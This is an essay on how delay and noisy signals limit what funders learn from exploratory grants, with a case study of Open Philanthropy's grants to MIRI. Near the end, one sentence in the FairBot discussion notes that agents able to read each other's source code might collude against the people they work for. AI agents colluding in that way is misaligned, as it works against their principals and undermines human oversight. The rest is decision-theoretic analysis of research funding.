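# Slow and ambiguous feedback as a limit on learning from exploratory research grants

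## What a grant can teach its funder, and how delay and noise reduce it

An exploratory grant funds research that will probably fail, partly so that the funder can learn whether the line of work deserves more money. Governments, foundations and small donor funds make such grants in medicine, engineering and, more recently, AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. These grants can do good in two ways. The research may succeed and produce a treatment, a theorem or a method that other researchers take up, which is valuable even if the funder learns nothing from it. The funder may also learn from the outcome how to spend its next, larger sum better.

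How much a funder learns from a grant depends on what it can observe. An idea may take ten years to prove useful, and until then the funder has papers, citations, the grantee's own reports and expert opinions. A signal is anything of this sort that the funder observes before the final outcome or in place of it. Simple arithmetic shows which signals would change a sensible funder's next decision.

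### Two reasons to fund research that will probably fail

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) makes a well-known case for funding research that is unlikely to succeed, and the case doesn't depend on the funder learning anything. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker he co-founded (now Coefficient Giving), would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The essay compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy is a "hits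 business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

That argument would hold even if the funder never learned how the grant turned out. It requires only that the funder have roughly the right estimates beforehand of the odds of success and the value of a success.

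Other funders list learning as a separate reason to make a grant. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is a non-profit that supports technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers. According to its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, it launched in December 2023 with a team that had already made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* includes both "hits-based giving" and "information value" among its criteria. The second means insights that could inform later grants by the fund or by others. The fund's example is its team's early support for Robert Miles, who makes explainer videos about AI safety, when other funders doubted the worth of technical communication aimed at the public. The team made that grant partly for "the prospect of learning whether this approach could be impactful". It now counts the grant among its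 better ones, has kept funding Miles, and credits the videos with reaching hundreds of thousands of new people.

This case is close to ideal for learning. A video finds its audience or fails to within weeks, and the people who saw the result also decided whether to pay for more videos. But the team could see only how many people the videos reached, not whether the videos have made a catastrophe from AI less likely, which is the fund's purpose. The fund also picked this example from among its successes. The example still shows that the learning motive is real and that a funder can act on what it sees.

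### The value of information

Around 1960, statisticians and engineers worked out how to calculate the value of an experiment before running it. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) starts with a decision-maker who lists the available actions, the possible states of the world and the experiments she could run. She assigns a probability to each state and a numerical payoff to each consequence. For each possible result of an experiment, she works out what she would believe and which action would then be best. She averages the payoffs of those best actions, weighting each by the current probability of the result that leads to it. The value of information is the amount by which this average exceeds the payoff of the action she would choose without the experiment. Subtracting the experiment's cost gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the net gain of sampling.

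If the same action comes out best after every possible result, the average is no higher than the payoff without the experiment, and the value is zero. So evidence that could change no decision is worth nothing, however interesting it may be. (It may of course satisfy curiosity, or help somebody else with a different decision.)

In a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, wanted a measure of information that took account of consequences as well as probabilities. Claude Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so news of financial ruin and news of an odd supper carry the same information if they are equally improbable. Howard used the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere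 between 0 and 2. Without further information, the best bid is 5/4, which yields an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while learning the exact rival bid would add 27/96.

The range of the rival's possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of the company's possible costs, yet knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. A company that knows the rival's bid can control whether it wins, while knowing its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, so pieces of evidence cannot always be valued separately.

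Howard's clairvoyant also sets an upper limit on the value of research, because no real study, with its errors and gaps, can be worth more than perfect information about the same question. Health economists use this limit to decide whether a clinical trial could repay its cost. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, their guidance for the field, that the right decision can be clear even when outcomes are very uncertain. A treatment's costs and effects may be very hard to estimate, yet every plausible combination of them may lead a health service to the same decision. More research would then narrow the estimates without changing the decision. Research funders, however, do not routinely use quantitative methods to set priorities, according to *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization*.

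### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering a $1 million probe: a small grant to test a new line of research. The funder puts the chance that the line is good at 20%. After the probe it can pay for a full follow-up programme, which gains $30 million net of its costs if the line is good and loses $10 million if it is not. (The dollars stand for whatever the funder values.)

Without a probe, the programme's expected value is 20% × $30 million minus 80% × $10 million, a loss of $2 million, so the funder does nothing and gets zero. If the probe revealed the truth perfectly, the funder would run the programme only for a good line, gaining $30 million 20% of the time. Perfect information is therefore worth $6 million.

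Real probes give imperfect signals. Suppose a positive result appears for 70% of good lines and 30% of bad ones, and the funder runs the programme only after a positive result. It then gains 20% × 70% × $30 million, or $4.2 million, from good lines and loses 80% × 30% × $10 million, or $2.4 million, on bad ones. The signal is worth the difference, $1.8 million. The same calculation for a 60/40 signal gives $3.6 million minus $3.2 million, or $0.4 million. For a 55/45 signal it gives $3.3 million minus $3.6 million, which is a loss. The 55/45 signal is therefore worth nothing, because a sensible funder would ignore a positive result and do what it would have done anyway.

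Whether a signal can change the funder's decision depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears when the research is good than when it is not. At a ratio of 1, the funder learns nothing. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The funder starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), and the programme breaks even at odds of 1 to 3 (a 25% chance), so a positive result must have a likelihood ratio of at least 1.33. In general, the required ratio is the expected loss from running the programme on bad lines divided by the expected gain from running it on good ones, here $8 million over $6 million. A 55/45 signal has a ratio of 1.22, which is too low.

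| Signal (positive for good / bad lines) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the line is good after a positive | Value if it arrives at once | Value after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | unlimited | 100% | $6.0M | $2.7M |
| 80/20 | 4.0 | 50% | $3.2M | $1.4M |
| 70/30 | 2.33 | 37% | $1.8M | $0.8M |
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 27% | $0.4M | $0.2M |
| 55/45 | 1.22 | 23% | 0 | 0 |

(The last column allows for a 15% chance each year that the decision lapses, which comes up below.)

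A signal can be worth buying even if most of its positive results are wrong. After a positive 70/30 result, the line has a 37% chance of being good, so 63% of the programmes the funder starts on such results will back a bad line. The signal also leads the funder to drop 30% of the good lines it tests. It still earns its $1.8 million because the successes are large. Nobody could tell from one such episode whether the funder had learned well or badly.

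The strength of evidence needed also depends on the prior. If the line had a 10% chance of being good and the payoffs stayed the same, a positive result would need a likelihood ratio of 3, and the 70/30 signal would be worthless too. Speculative research therefore needs either stronger evidence or a larger payoff before a probe can change the funder's decision. A funder who gives the line a 40% chance will run the programme by default, so only a negative result can have any value. A negative 60/40 result would lower the chance to 31%, still above the break-even point of 25%, and the funder would continue. The same is true of any funder who would renew a grant as readily after a disappointing report as after a good one. Such a funder may have excellent reasons for renewing, but the report has no learning value for them.

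### Why weak evidence can be worth nothing at all

A slightly informative signal can be worth nothing. In the example, every signal of this symmetric kind between 50/50 and about 57/43 has a value of exactly zero, and each further point of accuracy beyond that adds $140,000. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes the same pattern in general. For signals like these, value is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever the decision-maker's action changes.

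The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists the theorem's assumptions. The world has finitely many possible states, and the evidence has finitely many possible results. A single number describes how informative the evidence is, with zero meaning no information. As that number rises from zero, the probability of each result in each state changes smoothly. The decision-maker has a best plan that changes only gradually as the evidence becomes more informative, and that ignores the result when the evidence carries no information.

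Under these conditions, the value of information starts out flat. Free information never lowers the expected payoff, so if evidence is ever worth having, its value must at some point rise faster than its quantity. Chade and Schlee conclude that people will not buy small amounts of information. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, later found a condition on the evidence alone that guarantees the flat start, whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

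Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, so a small shift from inside that range doesn't change which action is best. The funder in the example starts at 20%, and doing nothing is best below 25%.

Grants can fail to meet these conditions. A funder who is indifferent between the programme and doing nothing, for example, has no flat region. If the prior chance were exactly 25%, the funder would be in this position, so any signal better than a coin toss would decide the choice, and even the 55/45 signal would be worth $0.75 million.

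The theorem also doesn't apply to evidence that is rare but decisive. Chade and Schlee give an example with two states and a result that can occur in only one of them. Even if that result is rare, it settles the question when it occurs, so the decision-maker's belief jumps instead of drifting. Suppose that one good line in twenty produces, within the probe, a breakthrough that no bad line could produce. That small chance is worth 20% × 5% × $30 million, or $0.3 million, while a 55/45 signal that arrives every time is worth nothing. For breakthroughs alone to repay the $1 million probe, one good line in six would have to produce one. The theorem is therefore less of a concern for hits-based giving, at least where a hit is unmistakable and comes early.

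Whitmeyer argues that the flat start depends on how one measures the quantity of information and who chooses its form. He measures quantity by how far the evidence moves beliefs on average. If the decision-maker gets the most useful experiment of each size, a small quantity of information can take the form of a small chance of a large shift in beliefs, so even the first small amount has positive marginal value. The flat start returns for nearly every prior belief if the decision-maker instead gets the least useful experiment of each size.

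A research funder is probably between these cases. It can ask for a test whose failure would be conclusive, but the grantee designs the work and writes the report. A competent team will usually produce some respectable papers whether its line of research is good or poor, so those papers are weak evidence, like the 55/45 signals in the example.

### What waiting costs

The figures so far are for a signal that arrives immediately. Suppose instead that the decision has a 15% chance of lapsing each year: the team scatters, another funder takes over the line of research, the field moves to a different method, or the money goes elsewhere. The probability that the decision is still open after five years is 0.85^5, or about 44%. This reduces the value of the 70/30 signal from $1.8 million to $0.8 million, which is less than the probe costs. A signal of that quality would have to arrive within about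 three and a half years to repay the probe. A signal that takes five years would need to be about 73/27.

A less accurate signal can therefore be more valuable than a more accurate one if it arrives sooner. An immediate 70/30 signal is worth more than an 80/20 signal that takes five years or perfect information that takes seven and a half years.

The 15% annual chance of lapsing is an assumption, and whether the probe is worth funding depends on it. At 5%, the same five-year wait keeps 77% of the value, and the 70/30 signal is worth $1.4 million, comfortably more than the probe costs. The break-even rate is about 11%. Few funders could say confidently whether their own rate is above or below that, though one working in a field that changes as fast as AI should presumably lean towards the higher rates.

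Health economists face the same problem. A trial can help only patients whose treatment is chosen after the results come in, so Fenwick and colleagues advise analysts to adjust for the time a study takes and to justify how long they assume the decision will stay relevant. In their example, perfect information about a choice between three treatments is worth two units of health per patient. With 100 patients a year over five years, that is 943 units after discounting, or about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. A shorter period would reduce the figure almost in proportion. Published analyses tend to assume one year and then ten to twenty, and Fenwick and colleagues found no clear justification for those periods.

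The multiplication can also work in a funder's favour, because evidence is useful each time somebody faces the choice. The ARM Fund's criterion explicitly includes the decisions of other grantmakers. If several funders would each run a separate programme in the same line of research, one probe could inform all their decisions, provided they hear of the result before making up their minds.

### Grants that teach nothing

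A grant with no learning value may still be a good grant. The $1 million probe with a 70/30 signal that takes five years has $0.8 million of learning value, so it needs another $0.2 million of direct value to break even. With a 55/45 signal, it has no learning value and needs the full $1 million in direct value. Karnofsky's hypothetical grant, which has a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, may easily break even on direct value alone.

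Funders go wrong when they use the prospect of learning to justify a grant whose direct value looks low, without asking which later decision would change. Their scoring systems can hide this. At the ARM Fund, managers score each proposal from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average passes a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. This score combines direct value and information value. The lead assessor's write-up may well separate them, but someone who later saw only the score could not tell whether the fund had expected to learn something, and so could not check whether it did.

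Failure by itself does not produce learning. A portfolio of long shots will have widely varying outcomes, but if that variation changes no later decision, a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent to it. Trying many projects has its own benefit when the funder can identify the good ones and expand them, but this requires a signal strong enough to tell which ones are good.

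### Four obstacles between a grant and a lesson

People who complain about slow and ambiguous feedback often conflate several problems that need different remedies. The outcome may come late, the funder may measure it with error, its cause may be unclear, or people may disagree about whether it is good.

Delay doesn't make a result less informative, but it makes the funder less likely to be able to use it (see the last column of the table). The usual remedy is a proxy milestone, an intermediate result used in place of an outcome that can't be observed yet. A proxy gives earlier but less accurate feedback, so it helps only if it tracks the outcome closely enough.

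Measurement error moves the two percentages of a signal closer together, from 80/20 to 70/30 and on towards 50/50. More measurement helps, sometimes by more than one would expect. In the example, a single 55/45 signal is worthless, but two with independent errors are together worth about $0.2 million. If both come back positive, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.49, which exceeds the 1.33 the funder needs. In Howard's bidding problem, too, the two pieces of knowledge were worth more together than apart. The gain from a second signal depends on the errors being independent, though. Two reviewers who trained in the same place and read the same summary may make the same mistake, and then the second opinion adds nothing.

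Even when everyone can see the outcome, a funder learns less from it if the cause is unclear. A project may succeed because the line of research is good, because the researcher would have done well at anything, or because someone else solved the hard part. Suppose the probe's result would be an 80/20 signal about the line, except that half the time the team's quality determines the result, and a positive result is then equally likely for good and bad lines. The signal drops to 65/35, and its value falls from $3.2 million to $1.1 million. The funder needs a comparison, such as a second team on the same line or the same team on another, because measuring the success more precisely won't recover the difference. In the Miles grant, for example, a large audience is good evidence for funding more videos by Robert Miles but weaker evidence for funding explainer videos by other people.

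Disagreement about what counts as good is a more fundamental problem, because the likelihood ratio assumes there is a fact about which lines of research are good. Fenwick and colleagues encounter a mild form of this disagreement over analytic methods, for instance over whose costs and benefits a study should count. They leave such choices out of their calculations because, they argue, no single method is correct and further research cannot reduce the disagreement.

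Suppose a funder gives equal credence to two schools of experts. By one school's standards, a certain kind of paper is a 70/30 signal that a line of research is good, and by the other's it is a 70/30 signal that the line is bad. Averaged over the two schools, the likelihood ratio is 1, so after reading the paper the funder still puts the chance that the line is good at 20%. Waiting will not help unless later events support one of the schools, and another reviewer only adds a vote to one side. In AI alignment, the systems that some of the research is meant for do not exist yet, so little has happened that could settle such disputes, and a funder's best available signal is often the opinion of experts who disagree about what would count as progress.

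## Expert opinion as the measure of success: Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four general-support grants, totaling about $14.6 million, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research meant to make advanced AI safe. Open Philanthropy explained the first grant at some length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. No experiment or product could show whether the research was succeeding, so Open Philanthropy relied mainly on expert opinion.

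MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years mostly writing and organising conferences about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. It worked outside academia, had a budget of about $2 million a year, and was one of the first groups to write in depth about AI alignment. Conversations with MIRI's staff had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make AI risk one of its focus areas.

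In its main research programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is itself a computer program with limited computing power. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives no guidance about an unproved conjecture or the output of a program that takes too long to run. MIRI called this problem logical uncertainty. Another problem, reflection, was how a system could trust the reasoning of a system like itself, such as an upgraded version of its own code. Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director at the time, explained the reasons for this work in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He doubted that anyone could make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He thought logic was the simplest setting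 in which to start building that understanding, though he didn't expect practical AI systems to run on logic.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one was a result on "logical induction" so new that MIRI had not written it up. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid work that Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers, might have helped with.

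Each of the four papers went to two of the funder's four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Logical induction had no external reviewer because MIRI asked the funder to keep it confidential temporarily. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. At the end, the advisers and three of the funder's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

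The external reviewers judged the papers on their argument, novelty, difficulty and contribution to the understanding of reasoning. The advisers judged how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

Reviewers of both kinds found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In the funder's summary of the advisers' view, MIRI's reviewed output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more. They generally did not think solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The funder called its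 judgement of relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

One paper did impress people. In it, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of reflection inside HOL, a formal logic that mathematicians and engineers use for computer-checked proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of the advisers called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to reason by heuristics instead of proving theorems. The other adviser who reviewed it thought it about as promising as typical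 AI safety proposals. Better technical reviewing could not have settled whether to fund more work of this kind, because reviewers could agree that a paper was hard and well executed and still disagree about whether the problem it addressed would ever arise.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review it gave $500,000. Many of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, it brought more people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The funder expected to renew the grant the next year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. It would then want a clearer case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from a machine-learning agenda that MIRI had announced in May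 2016, or other benefits.

### A forecast that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before sending the papers to the external reviewers, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would think and which responses the funder should treat as meaningful. Soares gave a rough estimate of an 8% to 25% chance that external reviewers would judge each of the four papers "good". He was more hopeful about the advisers' view of MIRI's progress on its own agenda, with "good" at 45% for one paper and 50% for another. His figures for the importance of that progress to AI risk were 20% and 15%.

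According to Open Philanthropy's summary, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, an unimpressed review has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and Open Philanthropy should have cut its grant very little in response.

A likelihood ratio needs both the probability that reviewers would call a paper "good" if MIRI's research was valuable and the probability that they would if it was not. Soares gave only one probability for each judgement. Suppose that his 20% for one of the papers applies to valuable research and that reviewers would praise worthless research 5% of the time. If a reviewer does not praise the paper, the ratio is 80 to 95, or 0.84, and a 20% chance that the research is valuable falls only to 17%. If the reviewer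 does praise it, the ratio is 4 and the chance rises to 50%. With the payoffs in the earlier worked example, commissioning this review would be worth $0.8 million, even though it would be favourable only 8% of the time. If reviewers would also praise worthless research 20% of the time, the review would be worth nothing. Beckstead could have found out which case MIRI had in mind by asking for each forecast twice, once assuming that MIRI had made real progress and once assuming that it had not.

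The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, as Soares expected, but this is poor evidence that he was right about the reason. An organisation with weak papers and a realistic idea of how academics receive them would have made the same forecast. Soares based his forecast partly on peer reviews MIRI had already received.

His forecasts also missed in ways that count against a ratio of 1, at least for technical quality. He gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, and its one external reviewer admired it. He said he would be surprised if anyone called the main result of a paper on learning from delayed observations incorrect. A reviewer of that paper found gaps in the proof of a central lemma and wrote that the result could not be considered established. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. The reviewers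 could evidently distinguish the quality of some of the papers. Dewey had reached a similar conclusion by 2017. He thought poor communication explained some of the lack of interest in MIRI's work but was unlikely to be the main explanation, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately.

It is harder to determine whether technical quality indicates relevance to safety. Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that the ideas people eventually use in a safe AI system will probably have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have had the idea themselves. He took difficult-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still trying to make sense of a confusing subject. On this view, an impressive paper might even be slight evidence against a line of research, so experts could read the same paper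 in opposite ways, as the two schools did in the earlier example. Yudkowsky may have been right about how such ideas develop, but a group that was making no progress could say the same thing, and no reviewer's opinion could then count against the group.

Open Philanthropy answered that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers. That is a reasonable defence of running the review, but it does not make the opinions of unimpressed reviewers more informative. Open Philanthropy seems to have understood this, since the first reason it gave for making a grant at all was its uncertainty about its own assessment.

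The choice of papers was also a problem. Soares thought that two of the papers on logical uncertainty were not particularly compelling separately. One gave a method for assigning probabilities that respected logical relations between claims, for instance that two contradictory claims cannot both be likely. The other gave a method for learning statistical patterns among claims. Simple versions of the two methods conflicted, and MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. External reviewers therefore read the two papers without seeing that result, which in MIRI's view made them interesting.

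### One enthusiastic review and three larger grants

*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains logical induction through a market. A reasoner treats each mathematical statement as a stock and sets a price for it every day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no reasonably fast program) and takes only bounded risks can make unlimited profits against its prices. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could keep profiting from it, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

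In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, earlier than it had planned, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and highly regarded in the field, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups working on AI risk. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

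Giving one favourable review more weight than several lukewarm ones can be sensible when praise is rare and therefore informative, as in the illustration above. However, a single reviewer is unreliable even in an established field such as biomedicine, and a funder that keeps consulting people will eventually find an enthusiast. Assume again that an expert praises valuable research 20% of the time and worthless research 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of twelve independent experts is enthusiastic is then 93% if the research is valuable and 46% if it is worthless. The ratio of these chances is about 2, compared with 4 for a single expert. The case of logical induction lies between the two, because it was a new result that most of the earlier reviewers had not seen. Even a ratio of 2 would raise a 20% chance that the research is valuable to about 34%, which is enough to change the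 decision in the worked example.

Dewey's own estimate in 2017 was lower, at about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people to build aligned AI. He would have put it at about 20% without competing approaches, in particular training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted to support some of the work, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it and partly for what it might teach the field. He wanted the field to be reasonably likely to find out if the research was more important than it looked, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

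Dewey also said what would most likely raise his estimate. He had found no case of anyone using a complete formal theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and he thought that attempts to do so would be very informative. Such an attempt could have served as a proxy milestone, because it was specific and even a failure would have taught the funder something. The write-ups of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 grants do not mention one.

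The later write-ups explain much less. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a grant to MIRI of $2.65 million over two years. The amount was based on the aggregated judgements of a committee that advised on grants connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7.7 million, setting the amount in the same way. Both times it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. The public explanations do not identify any result, good or bad, that affected the size of the grants, though the committee's members may have had good reasons for the amounts, and some may have seen work that MIRI had not published. Anyone trying to work out later which of the committee's beliefs were mistaken would have only the dollar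 amounts to go on.

### A failure in a different programme

By then MIRI's main effort had moved elsewhere. In 2017 its researchers had begun looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network little by little during training. In December 2019 MIRI described "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He cited no disproved theorem or failed experiment. The measure of failure was again expert opinion, this time that of the people who had led the research.

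Soares could not say why the project had failed. He mentioned several possible reasons, including mistakes in how MIRI had carried it out, the inherent difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. A funder would want to know which it was. If MIRI had executed a good idea badly, another team might deserve money to try again, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should get it. If the subject was very hard, the right response would depend on how much time remained, and Soares thought there was little. MIRI's own researchers drew different conclusions. Some left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

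This failure is weak evidence about whether the reviewers were right in 2016. They had assessed Agent Foundations, and the project that failed was a later, mostly unpublished one with a different aim. The two projects shared some people and assumptions, so the failure might be evidence about the team, but that evidence is also weak, because a long shot will probably fail whoever attempts it. If an excellent team had a 10% chance of success and a mediocre one 3%, their chances of failure would be 90% and 97%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.93.

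General support weakened the connection further. MIRI did not need permission to drop a line of research it no longer believed in, which is an advantage in exploratory work. But general support also meant that Open Philanthropy had carefully reviewed one programme and then paid largely for an organisation whose leaders were most excited about another.

Secrecy prevented much of the learning that was still possible. MIRI kept most of its research private by default because it worried that publishing it could speed up the development of superhuman AI, and it warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Its funders may have learned more in private. But without the details, other researchers could not tell which mistakes to avoid, and other funders could not judge which of Soares's explanations was most plausible. The failure could therefore inform very few later decisions. The loss was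 perhaps smaller than it would have been in an established field, since few outsiders were qualified to judge even MIRI's published work. And if publication really would have brought a catastrophe closer, avoiding that was worth losing the feedback.

Potential donors still had trouble judging MIRI's record five years later. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), one of them asked which projects had been great successes and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Both judgements may be correct. The employee thought MIRI's staff seemed well calibrated about their projects' odds of success, but gave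 no figures that a donor could check. The employee also said that people overrate the role of secrecy in MIRI's decision not to publish full lists of its outputs and spending, and that the main reason is that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one.

### Why MIRI gave up Agent Foundations

By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. It aimed to persuade policymakers and the public that frontier AI development must stop and that governments need an "off-switch" for it (MIRI, 2024). In the same newsletter, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI still called some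 of the team's work "stellar".

MIRI's leaders had thus moved closer to one of the advisers' 2016 conclusions, that Agent Foundations was a poor bet if deep learning advanced quickly. But they still did not share the advisers' preference for research on existing machine-learning methods. In 2020 they had said that they were disappointed with their own project but remained as pessimistic as before about most other alignment proposals.

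MIRI said it parted with the team because of the speed of AI progress. Open Philanthropy could have revised its opinion of Agent Foundations on the same grounds without funding MIRI, by watching what AI companies released. The announcement contained no result from the research itself that counted against the agenda.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Some mathematicians now treat results from MIRI's circle as a useful starting point. Levine begins the mathematical sections of his survey with a theorem by Yudkowsky, Christiano and four co-authors about FairBot, a program that plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot can read its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. The theorem shows that two FairBots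 cooperate rather than wait forever for each other. Other researchers have since checked cooperation of this kind in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Levine also presents logical induction as a precise way for an agent to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before the agent has a proof.

Levine calls the FairBot theorem a "proof of concept". It might help AI agents to cooperate where people cannot, but agents that can read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for. In his account of logical induction, he names no AI system built or repaired with it. One of his open problems might provide some quick feedback. The problem is to find how long a proof two FairBots must be able to search for before they cooperate, and he suggests starting with two actual programs and tabulating the answer.

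Citations are a weaker sign of influence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), on learning among many agents, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) both cite "Embedded Agency", Garrabrant and Abram Demski's exposition of the Agent Foundations problems. These citations show that people outside MIRI still find the work worth mentioning, but researchers cite useful framings whether or not those framings make AI safer.

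The unfavourable assessments focus on the lack of tests. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended the field as something between mathematics and science and wrote that "it's hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to his own work. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. An anonymous critic, who does not work on AI safety, answered that people and current AI models are both partly agent-like and easy to study. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic argued, there is little reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI systems. Another commenter replied that Turing machines, information theory and several of Einstein's ideas began as abstract reasoning, and that a few such successes could justify many failures. The critic accepted that theory matters but pointed out that scientists kept those ideas only after checking them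 against observations.

The defender is right that theory often comes before experiment. But the critic has the stronger argument about learning, because a funder cannot use a rare success to guide its next grant until someone can recognise it as one.

No outcome has settled the 2016 disagreement. The mathematics has lasted better than the comparison with a graduate student might suggest, though that comparison was mostly about earlier and narrower papers. The advisers mainly doubted that such mathematics would make real AI systems safer. They expected the work to be least useful if deep learning became the dominant way of building AI. It since has, which makes their doubt more pressing but doesn't prove it correct. Dewey's 2017 test, using one of these theories to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, would still be the most direct evidence.

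## How well reviewers and early citations identify good research: evidence from biomedicine

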